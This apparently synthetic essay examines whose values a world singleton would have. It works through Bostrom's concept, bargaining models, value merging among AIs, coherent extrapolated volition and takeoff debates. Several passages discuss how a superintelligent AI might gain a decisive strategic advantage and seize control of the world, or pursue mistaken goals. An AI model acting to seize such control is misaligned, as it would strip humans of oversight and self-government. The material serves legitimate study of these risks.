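# Whose values a world singleton would have: merger, one agent's rule, selection, and the multipolar alternative

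## What a singleton is and what it would mean for it to have values

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and applied it to humanity's long-run future. The agency might be a parliament, a tyrant or a machine, as long as nobody could overrule it. The definition doesn't specify what the agency would use its position for.

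In the note, published in a philosophy journal in 2006, Bostrom gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Most governments have a good deal of this control within their borders. Security against every threat is much rarer, because a government lacks it if its neighbours can invade or its generals can topple it. Both powers also depend on who is within reach. Two singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay nearby.

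Bostrom's examples of singletons vary widely. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) whose plans no other entity could thwart. It could be a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler, in which everyone comes to share the same values or enforce the same moral code. A singleton could contain many people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and let them or their representatives decide what it does. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

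On Bostrom's account, these cases have in common the ability to solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, the standard example, each side gains by arming whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none did. A singleton could stop the race. It could also stop a rush to colonise space that used up resources everyone might have shared. But the same power would leave no outside rival to limit the damage if the singleton went wrong.

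### World governments, superpowers and the United Nations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. The international lawyer Richard Falk, whom the entry cites, thinks this requires at least compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party according to law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. For Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, it requires a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

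A government that met Falk's conditions would come close to being a singleton, because disarmed states could hardly threaten it. Bostrom treats world government as one kind of singleton among many. Whether a world government is a singleton depends more on its power than on its title. Immanuel Kant feared that laws would lose their force as a government widened its range, until a "soulless despotism" gave way to anarchy. A world government in that condition would be supreme only in name. But a machine that quietly prevented war could be a singleton even without courts or ministries.

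The United Nations has 193 members, nearly every country in the world, but is far from being a singleton. Under its Charter, it is based on the sovereign equality of its members and may not intervene in their domestic affairs, except through enforcement measures against threats to peace. Its members pay its expenses. They agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but any of the five permanent members can veto a decision that is not procedural. According to the United Nations' *The Essential UN*, the organisation has no standing army or police force and must ask member states for soldiers. Because it depends for money and troops on the governments it is supposed to restrain, it cannot guarantee its supremacy over them, least of all over the five that can veto its decisions.

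A leading power is also different from a singleton. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro (2011) examined a unipolar world, meaning one with a single superpower. He argued that if the superpower stays engaged abroad, minor powers that refuse to accommodate it have no other great power to protect them, so they try to change the status quo in their favour, and conflict becomes likely. If it disengages, it gives up much of its influence. Either way, it cannot easily use its strength to get what it wants peacefully. A singleton could do so, or could at least keep resistance from ever threatening its position.

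The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers remain and none can overrule the rest. Scholars of international relations usually reserve the word "multipolar" for worlds with three or more great powers, but the exact number matters little for the contrast with a singleton, so the Cold War, with two superpowers, counts as multipolar here. The literature on artificial intelligence uses the word similarly. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, applies it to any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

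### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considers the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. One of his reasons is that social organisation has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, a trend that would end in a single unit if it continued. Another is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and artificial intelligence could make the whole world easier to control. He also thinks that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and use it to keep everyone else from catching up. Finally, support for a singleton could grow as coordination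 problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

These grounds are not equally strong. A trend towards fewer and larger units might stop at five units, or at two. Technology could help or hinder a singleton, and Bostrom acknowledges that wider use of cryptography could make a centralised one harder to build. The argument from a decisive lead doesn't depend on a trend. It requires only one breakthrough big enough to give its holder what later writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, and the will to use it before others copy the technology. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so another thousand years of rival powers would not refute the hypothesis. Bostrom's considered opinion is that the hypothesis is "more likely true than not", but he doesn't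 derive this from a calculation.

### What its values would be

Speaking of a singleton's values treats an entire world order as one agent, which is not always justified. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity counts as a singleton only if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Supreme power alone does not guarantee even rough coherence. Suppose three blocs govern the world through a council, with one vote each, and must choose between parks, roads and telescopes. The first bloc ranks them in that order, the second prefers roads, then telescopes, then parks, and the third prefers telescopes, then parks, then roads. Majorities favour parks over roads, roads over telescopes, and telescopes over parks, so whatever the council builds, two of the three blocs would vote to replace it. To settle on one option, the council needs an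 additional rule, such as a fixed order of voting, and the outcome then depends partly on that rule.

If a singleton is coherent enough to have values at all, its values are whatever its decisions steer the world towards. These may be quite different from the purposes stated in its constitution. If a world republic's constitution promised to preserve the forests, but its budgets, courts and officials reliably produced farmland instead, the republic would value farmland.

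A singleton's values may also differ from those of the people under it. Dante, writing in the early fourteenth century, thought that a universal monarch would be safe to obey because a ruler with no rivals, who already possessed everything, would desire nothing more and would keep the lesser kings at peace within their borders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Waltz, a twentieth-century theorist of international relations, thought instead that a world government would behave like a domestic one and pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of the interests and freedom of states. Waltz's view seems safer to rely on, because Dante's argument works only for a ruler who wants nothing beyond possessions. Rulers may also want glory, obedience or the triumph of a faith, which owning everything would not give them.

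The gap could be wider still if the singleton were a machine. It might pursue a goal that its builders gave it by mistake, and then neither the founders nor the subjects would have wanted the result. LessWrong's entry *Singleton* includes the extreme case of a singleton that destroys the civilisation it has come to rule, which would still meet the definition.

So one has to ask whose preferences a singleton's decisions reflect, not just who set it up or who lives under it. The candidates include the founders, the officials who run it, everyone alive at the time, and people not yet born. Or the decisions might reflect nobody's preferences.

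Two institutions can count the same parties and still reach opposite decisions because they give them different weights. In the United Nations General Assembly every member has one vote, whatever its size, but in the Security Council only five members have a veto. A singleton might weight parties equally, or by population, wealth or military strength. Giving every state an equal say would not give every person an equal say, because states differ in population.

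A full account of a singleton's values also has to say how long they would last. Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever if security technology let it prevent every internal challenge. Writers on the long-run future use the term "lock-in" for a state of affairs in which a set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Even weak institutions show a little lock-in. The UN Charter still names the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as a permanent member of the Security Council, decades after that state dissolved, and Russia holds its seat with the same veto. A singleton could fix its weights far more firmly, or it could build in regular elections so that its values changed with those of its citizens.

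### Some tools, and a toy case

Arguments about how rival parties would settle on a singleton's values use a few ideas from economics and decision theory. The most basic is the utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants, including how it weighs risks. The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 10. If the agent is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and tossing a fair coin for the best or the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 5, because a gamble's utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities (½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5).

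The choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary. A scale from 0 to 1,000 would represent the same agent and predict the same choices. So 5 on one agent's scale and 5 on another's are not equal amounts of anything, and anyone who wants to add them must first decide how much weight to give each scale.

A Pareto improvement, named after Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off. Recognising one requires no rate of exchange between one party's gains and another's losses. If one farmer has more water than he needs and his neighbour has more seed, a swap can help both. Such improvements are a natural basis for bargains because neither side has a reason to refuse. But the definition doesn't settle how the parties should share the gain, and what counts as an improvement depends on the starting point. If a robber returns half his loot because he would rather have a quiet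 life than keep that half, he makes a Pareto improvement on the situation just after the robbery, even though his victim is still worse off than before it.

An agent's attitude to gambles depends heavily on whether it has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose that an agent's utility is the square root of its resources. Then 25 units give a utility of 5 and 100 units give a utility of 10, so four times the resources are only twice as good. A coin toss for 100 units or nothing is worth 5 to this agent, the same as 25 units for certain, so it would prefer a sure 50 to the toss. An agent that values every unit equally would be indifferent between the toss and the sure 50. A person who wants a comfortable life is like the first agent, while someone who wants as many temples or happy people as possible may be much closer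 to the second.

Parties can also settle a dispute over who controls a singleton by holding a lottery, in which they agree on the odds in advance and a random draw gives one of them full control. A war with the same odds is also a gamble, but it destroys things. Because a lottery avoids this destruction, its losers may still have their armies after the draw.

In a simple example, two factions, A and B, want to run the world in different ways. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has a 40% chance. The 100 units of resources at stake stand for all the land, energy and labour the victor could use. The victor gets whatever is left of the 100 units after the fight and imposes its values, and the loser gets nothing. Both factions know the odds. Each cares only about the resources that serve its own goals, and would accept any arrangement that served those goals better than fighting.

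The factions could go to war over the 100 units, divide them, hand them all to a common decision-maker with instructions from both sides, or draw lots for all of them. Which option they would prefer depends on how quickly returns diminish for each faction, how many units a war would destroy, and whether either side could trust the other to keep an agreement.

Theorists disagree about how such contests would end, whether between two factions or across a whole world. Some expect the parties to merge their values and give control to a decision-maker that pursues a combination of their goals. Others expect one agent's values to prevail, because it wins outright or gains a lead that leaves it no reason to bargain. An agreed lottery would also result in one agent's values prevailing, but by consent. More sceptical theorists think competition and self-organisation would shape the values of any eventual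 singleton without anybody choosing them. Some would prefer that no singleton form and that several powers keep one another in check.

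## The case that a singleton would merge its members' values

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade with each other or merge. Trading has costs, since the companies must bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each lacks information the other has. Merging saves some of that expense but adds agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. In *trade or merge?*, a post to a futurist mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) argued that two AIs would face the same choice and that merging would suit them much better than it suits companies.

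The two AIs would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it everything they knew and owned. They would only have to check their successor while building it, because afterwards it would pursue the goal they had agreed on. A company's owners, by contrast, have to watch its managers for as long as the company exists. Dai thought this check would be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI was running. If he is right, AIs could keep merging until they had voluntarily formed a singleton, whose values would be a weighted average of all their utility functions.

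Some minds might be unable to merge but able to rewrite their own goals. Dai suggested that a group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. He added that when only two such groups remained, there would be no third party left to trust, so the process might stop before it produced a singleton.

Dai's argument gives agents a reason to merge instead of trading. It doesn't explain why a strong agent would do either when it could fight, or how the agents would choose the weights for their values.

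### Compromise or winner-takes-all

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) compared compromising with fighting by imagining two ideologies racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. One side, the deep ecologists, wants to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The other, the animal welfarists, wants to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this means eliminating most habitats. Each side rates its own victory at 100 and its defeat at 0. They are equally likely to win, so each expects 50 from the race.

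Suppose instead that the welfarists offer to eliminate only 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't need. They would keep some of every species and add robots or simulations that behave like wildlife but don't suffer. Tomasik supposed that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. The figures are invented, but the same kind of gain is possible whenever each side can give up what matters least to it and keep what matters most.

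Tomasik admitted that the terms depend on each side's probability of winning if the fight went on, and have little to do with fairness. That probability depends on the side's money, political support, technology and likely growth. He wrote that "might makes right" in such bargains and saw no way around it. A movement that is small now but growing should therefore be wary of settling early, just as a promising company's founders should be wary of selling it cheaply. By the same logic, those who could never win a fight, such as farm animals or people not yet born, count only as far as some stronger party cares about them.

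The gains can also be small or nil. Suppose one faction wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and both value every unit equally. If a fight would destroy nothing, neither faction gains by instead splitting the resources in proportion to their chances of winning. Tomasik's follow-up for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), describes two superpowers whose rule would lead to amounts of suffering that differ by only 2%. Using deliberately cautious numbers, he assumed that compromise would reduce the expected suffering by about one part in a thousand. An agent with increasing returns would rather gamble than compromise. If a mind's value rises with the square of its size, half the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so an even chance of getting everything is twice as good as a guaranteed half.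 Tomasik thought such agents were rare.

Tomasik's remarks on space settlement also support Dai's preference for merging over trading. A message from a galaxy at the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across, would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the answer would take another 55 million to return. Tomasik thought a deal would be easiest to reach before anyone left Earth. The factions could allocate different regions in advance, or agree on one mixture of their values and send it everywhere, which would stop any of them from cheating by colonising more than its share. Both plans depend on the settlers keeping their goals for billions of years, which he thought would be very hard to ensure.

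### Which deals beat a fight

James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) shows when two rivals would both prefer a deal to a war. Suppose they dispute something divisible that is worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A *c*A and B *c*B. War is then worth *p* − *c*A to A, which will accept any larger share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *c*B to B, which will accept any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. Both prefer any division between those limits to fighting. The width of this bargaining range is *c*A + *c*B, the total cost of the war, so some deal is available whenever war is costly.

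In the example of factions A and B, suppose that a fight would destroy 10 of the 100 units and that each faction values every unit equally. A can expect 54 units from fighting (60% of 90) and B can expect 36. Any deal that gives A between 54 and 64 units is therefore better for both than fighting.

Diminishing returns widen the range of splits that both factions prefer to fighting. If each faction's utility is the square root of its share, having everything is worth 1. Even if the fight destroyed nothing, it would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which are their chances of winning. A would do better with any share above 36%, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, and B would do better with any share above 16%. A 60/40 split gives A about 0.77 and B about 0.63, so both do much better than they would by fighting.

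Fearon was trying to explain why states go to war even when there are deals both sides would prefer. He attributed this mainly to states hiding information from each other and making promises they can't be trusted to keep. His bargaining range shows that a compromise is available, but not which one the states would choose.

### How to choose one deal from the range

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out a few conditions that a reasonable settlement between two parties should meet. No other available deal should be better for both. If the parties are in identical positions, they should get the same. Rescaling either party's utility function should change nothing, because its scale is arbitrary. Removing deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway should not change their choice. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. It selects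 the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed.

In the version of the example with a destructive fight and equally valued units, A's fallback is 54 units and B's is 36. That leaves 10 units for the factions to share, and the product of their gains is largest when each gains 5. Nash's solution is therefore 59 units for A and 41 for B. In the square-root version, it gives A about 61% and B about 39%.

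*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) shows that Nash's rule still follows if we replace the condition that no better deal is available with the condition that both parties do better than their fallbacks. Nash also derived the rule in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) by modelling the negotiation itself as a game. These results make the rule less arbitrary than a bare formula, though real negotiators may not behave as the conditions require.

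A weaker side can gain more from compromise than a stronger one under Nash's rule. Tomasik applied the rule to a version of his example in which the deep ecologists had an 80% chance of winning and the animal welfarists 20%. The compromise was worth about 88 to the ecologists, compared with 80 from fighting, and about 34 to the welfarists, compared with 20.

But the rule gives less to parties that dislike risk. Suppose that A values every unit equally, B's utility is still the square root of its share, and the fight would destroy nothing. Nash's solution now gives A about 73% and B only about 27%. B accepts because it dislikes the gamble of fighting more than A does. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) finds that the more risk-averse party also gets less in a different model, where tougher bargaining makes the talks more likely to collapse. A merger on such terms would favour people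 who wanted as many temples as possible over people who only wanted a comfortable life, even if the two groups had equal armies.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of Nash's conditions and again got a unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. In the version with fallbacks of 54 and 36, this also gives 59 and 41. Suppose, though, that B's generals would veto any deal that left B with fewer than 41 units. Nash's solution doesn't change, because the veto only removes deals that the factions weren't going to choose. But A's greatest possible gain falls from 10 to 5, while B's is still 10. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule therefore gives B twice as much of the surplus as A, so A gets about 57 units and B about 43. The factions would also have to bargain over which rule to use.

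### Why the merged values might be a weighted sum

Dai assumed without argument that a merged agent would maximise a weighted average of its founders' utility functions. The economist John Harsanyi had provided an argument for this in 1955. He assumed that each member of a group ranks gambles by their expected utility and that the group does the same. He also assumed that if all the members are indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too. From these assumptions he proved that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members'. If the group also prefers whatever some members prefer and no one opposes, the weights can all be positive.

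A case with two members shows how the proof works. One project would give A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 0, and another would do the reverse. Choosing between these projects by coin toss gives each member an expected utility of 5. A third, shared project would give each member 5 for certain. Both members are indifferent between the coin toss and the shared project, so the group must be indifferent too. Its utility for the shared project must therefore be halfway between its utilities for the other two. If the same condition must hold for every possible gamble, the group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

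One can reject Harsanyi's assumptions, which allow a group to prefer the shared project to the coin toss only if its members do. A group that cared about equality for its own sake might prefer the project even if its members didn't, because the coin toss always leaves a loser.

The members also need to agree on probabilities. Dai suggested in a note to his post that agents who disagreed could average their beliefs as well as their utility functions, but the merged agent might then refuse deals that both members wanted. Suppose A is 80% sure that a drought is coming and B is 80% sure that it isn't. If the drought came, a project would make A gain 10 and B lose 10, and if it didn't, the project would do the opposite. Each expects to gain 6 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), so both want the project. A merged agent that weighted them equally would find that the gains and losses cancelled out whether or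 not the drought came, and would reject the project if it cost anything to build.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, but the factions can set them by bargaining. In the square-root version of the example, a decision-maker that gave A's utility a weight of 5 and B's a weight of 4 would choose the same 61/39 division as Nash's rule. The factions could therefore build an agent with those weights instead of signing a treaty. Both would start with the same division, but the agent would keep looking for changes that raised the weighted sum, so it could respond to discoveries the treaty's drafters hadn't anticipated.

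The strong would not accept weights that ignored the balance of power. Stuart Armstrong made this point in *Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post about a galactic republic that meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. A common way to put two utility functions on the same scale is to set each party's worst attainable outcome at 0 and its best at 1. If the republic and the slug merged on that basis, a sizeable part of the galaxy's industry would go towards pleasing the slug.

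Armstrong proposed scaling each party's utility function so that 0 is what it would have without a deal and 1 is what it would have if it controlled all the other's decisions. The republic could gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug. Stretching so small a gain over the whole scale multiplies the republic's utility function enormously, so its wishes dominate the sum. This roughly matches the balance of power between the republic and the slug, but Dai objected that if two parties valued resources linearly, the method could give everything to whichever was slightly richer. He thought that to leave nobody worse off, one generally had to pick the deal first and then derive the weights from it.

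### Trading for moral reasons

Many of the parties who might shape a singleton would have moral goals and might hesitate to bargain over them. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) argued that they shouldn't hesitate. He defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the exchange, though neither has changed the other's mind.

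Moral trade can work even between direct opponents. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a charity that campaigns for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, and both think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000 instead. Such a deal can work even if they have some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the original donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Both should still agree to the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

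A few people have tried moral trade on a larger scale. During the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of a minor candidate in closely fought states with supporters of a major one in safe states, so that they could swap votes. Thousands took part, and a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of vote swapping. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to take offsetting donations to the Republicans and the Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. These cases show that strangers will sometimes trade for moral reasons when somebody sets up a market. But they are tiny compared with ordinary commerce, and Ord doubted that moral trade could ever bring gains on the same scale.

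He pointed out that a moral trade is sure to improve things only in the eyes of those who make it. Outsiders may think it makes the world worse, and some people might take up bad habits hoping that others would pay them to stop. If the parties to a bargain were founding a singleton, everyone else would have to live with the result.

In their 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagined a moral trade between a majority with common-sense moral views and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each could get nearly everything it wanted. Groups that wanted the same resources could sometimes share them. For example, a group that cared only about bliss and one that cared mainly about wisdom could agree to create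 beings who were both very blissful and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected superintelligent advisers to help groups find such deals, negotiate them more easily and draw up contracts that nobody could break.

They also thought that compromise could fail badly. The gains shrink if the main parties value every extra unit of resources equally, however many they have and however far in the future they get them. Each party then wants all the galaxies, and no use of a galaxy may suit two of them. Similar values can even make things worse. Two groups that both prize worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The parties might do better with goods that all of them value no matter who provides them, which some writers call moral public goods.

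When the parties bargain matters for the same reason. People whose main wishes take few resources to satisfy might settle for a modest share today. Once they were immensely rich, they would already have met those wishes, and any remaining ones might be for more of everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse concluded that the same bargaining procedure could produce very different results depending on when the parties used it.

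They listed other obstacles, such as power being concentrated among so few people that none of them held the best moral views, or a majority banning what a minority valued most. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill called trade between people with different values the most likely route to a nearly ideal future, but put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be. That figure is a personal guess, and it concerns a different question from Dai's. A singleton could merge its members' values exactly as they had agreed and still produce a mediocre world by the standards of the best moral view.

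### A merger by design

A bargain gives most weight to whoever is strong when the parties make it. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of merger, called coherent extrapolated volition. The builders of a very powerful AI would instruct it to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together, rather than give it their own values. The AI would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, and blocking an action would take less agreement than approving one. Yudkowsky hoped, among other things, that people would have less reason to fight over who built the AI if it would serve everyone regardless.

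This proposal would merge people's values by looking for agreement among people as they might become, rather than by compromising between their current wants in proportion to their power. It works only if there is enough of that agreement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse gave reasons to doubt. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more, as two walkers who set out in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but can be far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who both came to believe that only happiness mattered could disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of mind could have them. People might also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much to trust their first intuitions.

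Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up further together" might bring their values closer, since they would have influenced one another. But the designers would have to decide how much influence to simulate, and that choice could shape the result. If little agreement emerged, the AI would do little. It might still prevent murder and war, since nearly everyone would support that, and leave people to settle the rest themselves.

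Strong factions would also have to accept the plan. Suppose that faction A has only a tenth of the world's people but a 60% chance of winning a war. A merger by headcount might give A about 10 of the 100 units, far less than the 54 it could expect from fighting. A would refuse if it acted only on self-interest, but it might agree out of fairness or because it expected others to adopt its views after reflection.

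### Values that are not for sale

All these schemes assume that the parties will trade one thing for another, but people often refuse to trade what they hold sacred. Tomasik cited findings that offering people money for a concession on a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise. But he also noted that they are more willing to give up one sacred thing in exchange for another, so a merger might still be possible if the parties exchanged concessions of that kind. Similarly, Ord suggested that moral trade could use a currency that buys only moral services.

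An absolute value also creates a mathematical problem. Suppose a believer would most like to keep a holy city and gain a coin, would next prefer to keep the city without the coin, and would least like to lose the city. Expected utility theory implies that the believer would accept some risk of losing the city, perhaps one in many trillions, to get the coin. A believer who would refuse that gamble at any odds has no ordinary utility function to include in Harsanyi's sum.

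Whether this prevents a merger depends on who else wants the city. If the other parties don't care about it, they can promise to leave it alone and divide everything else as before. But if two faiths each demand sole possession, they can't divide the city between them. Fearon's range assumes that the parties can split what they are disputing, so in this case it may contain no deal that both would accept.

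### Threats made to gain bargaining weight

A party can improve its terms by making the alternative worse for the other side. In the version of the example where a fight would destroy 10 units, Nash's solution gives A 59 and B 41. If A credibly vows to burn much of what remains should it start to lose, a victorious B would get only 50 units instead of 90. B's fallback then drops from 36 to 20, while A's stays at 54. That leaves a surplus of 26 units to share, and Nash's solution gives A 67 and B 33. A gains 8 units without becoming more likely to win, so power-weighted compromise would reward a willingness to make destructive threats as well as strength.

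MacAskill and Moorhouse worried about threats aimed at what others value. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. The animal lover loses whether they give in or the threat is carried out. If people carrying out such threats used 1% of all resources to produce the worst things they could, the value of the future would fall by about two percentage points on a view that counts goods and bads equally, and the whole future would be worse than nothing on a view that counts bads a hundred times as heavily.

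One defence is to set the fallbacks at what each party would have got if nobody had made any threats. Armstrong distinguished offers, which improve on the default, from threats, which make it worse. With the fallbacks fixed at 54 and 36, A would gain nothing from its vow. But A could claim that burning everything in retreat had always been its military doctrine, and so was part of the default. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought an objective line might be very difficult to draw, since existing laws against extortion and blackmail still leave room for threats that destroy value. If the parties expected threats to count, each would have a reason to prepare some before the talks began.

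## The case that one agent's values would prevail

The weaker side can bargain over values only if it can impose some loss on the stronger side. Suppose that faction A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 99%, and that a war would destroy only 1 of the 100 units. A can then expect about 98 units from fighting and B about 1. A deal would save only the 1 unit that war would destroy, and Nash's solution splits it evenly, giving A about 98.5 units and B about 1.5. If the factions merged on those terms, their common decision-maker would give B's wishes almost no weight, and that weight would fall to zero as A's advantage became total.

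In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a total advantage of this kind a decisive strategic advantage. An agent with such an advantage may still choose to bargain, out of kindness or caution, but nobody can force it to. If the agent forms a singleton, the singleton would have that agent's values.

### From a lead to a singleton

According to Bostrom, whether a lead becomes a singleton depends mostly on the length of what he calls the takeoff, the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project to begin it will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, copying and stealing from one another. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen. In past technological races, followers usually caught up within a few months to a few years.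 The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Bostrom thought a lead of months in superintelligence might give the first machine enough time to stop its rivals and establish a singleton.

An agent able to take over the world would also have to want to do so. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. According to the magazine Dialogue, Americans seriously discussed building up their arsenal and threatening the Soviet Union with a first strike. In *Superintelligent takeover*, the magazine's editor, Walker, followed Bostrom in attributing their restraint to human considerations that might not hold back a dominant AI.

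Bostrom considered several reasons why a machine might be more willing than people to seize control. Extra resources matter less to people who already live well, so they would gain little from ruling everyone else and could lose a great deal by trying. A machine that wanted as much of something as possible might take the gamble at much worse odds. Human conquerors also depend on generals and officials with ambitions of their own, whereas a machine could use copies of itself that shared its goal. Many people would also be too horrified by the killing, or too unsure of the outcome, to try.

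The American case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States may never have had a decisive advantage. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. Human scruples could also restrain a powerful machine, because one that faithfully served a government would be held back by whatever held back the government. Bostrom's argument applies best to a machine that pursues large goals of its own.

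### Whether one project could outrun the world

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. "Foom" was their nickname for a sudden takeoff. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011.

Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to use each improvement to find the next. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each atom that splits causes, on average, slightly fewer than one more to split, and keeps growing if it causes slightly more than one. A project might therefore look unremarkable until it crossed a threshold, and then advance too fast for anyone to copy it. He also argued that a modest change in design can greatly increase what a mind can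 do, since human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

Hanson argued that farming and industry each made the human economy grow much faster, but their pioneers didn't end up owning the world, because others copied them and traded with them. He expected an AI to need a great deal of knowledge and many specialised tools, which many teams would develop and sell to one another. He therefore expected a project that tried to make everything itself to fall behind those that traded.

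Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much of its progress one project could keep to itself. Since 2008, AI development has fit Hanson's view better in one respect, because several companies compete at the frontier and learn from one another's methods. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AIs do most of the research on AI, so competition before that point doesn't refute it.

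Yudkowsky later had a similar dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a more gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains Yudkowsky's reply with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms the world in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Progress at a constant growth rate can therefore still leave rivals little time to respond.

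### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a country whose economy grows until all the others are negligible. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AIs and robots could do all the work, an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and bigger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

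Forethought illustrates the idea with a formula in which a country's output after *t* years is *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant, so its growth rate is always *k* times its current output. Suppose country A starts at 60, B starts at 40, and *k* is 0.001. At first, A grows at 6% a year and B at 4%. After 10 years, A produces 150 and B about 67. After 15 years, A produces 600 and B 100. One year later, A produces 1,500 and B about 111, so A's share of the total has risen from 60% to 93%. The formula gives A infinite output before the end of the 17th year, so it can only describe an economy that is still far from its physical limits.

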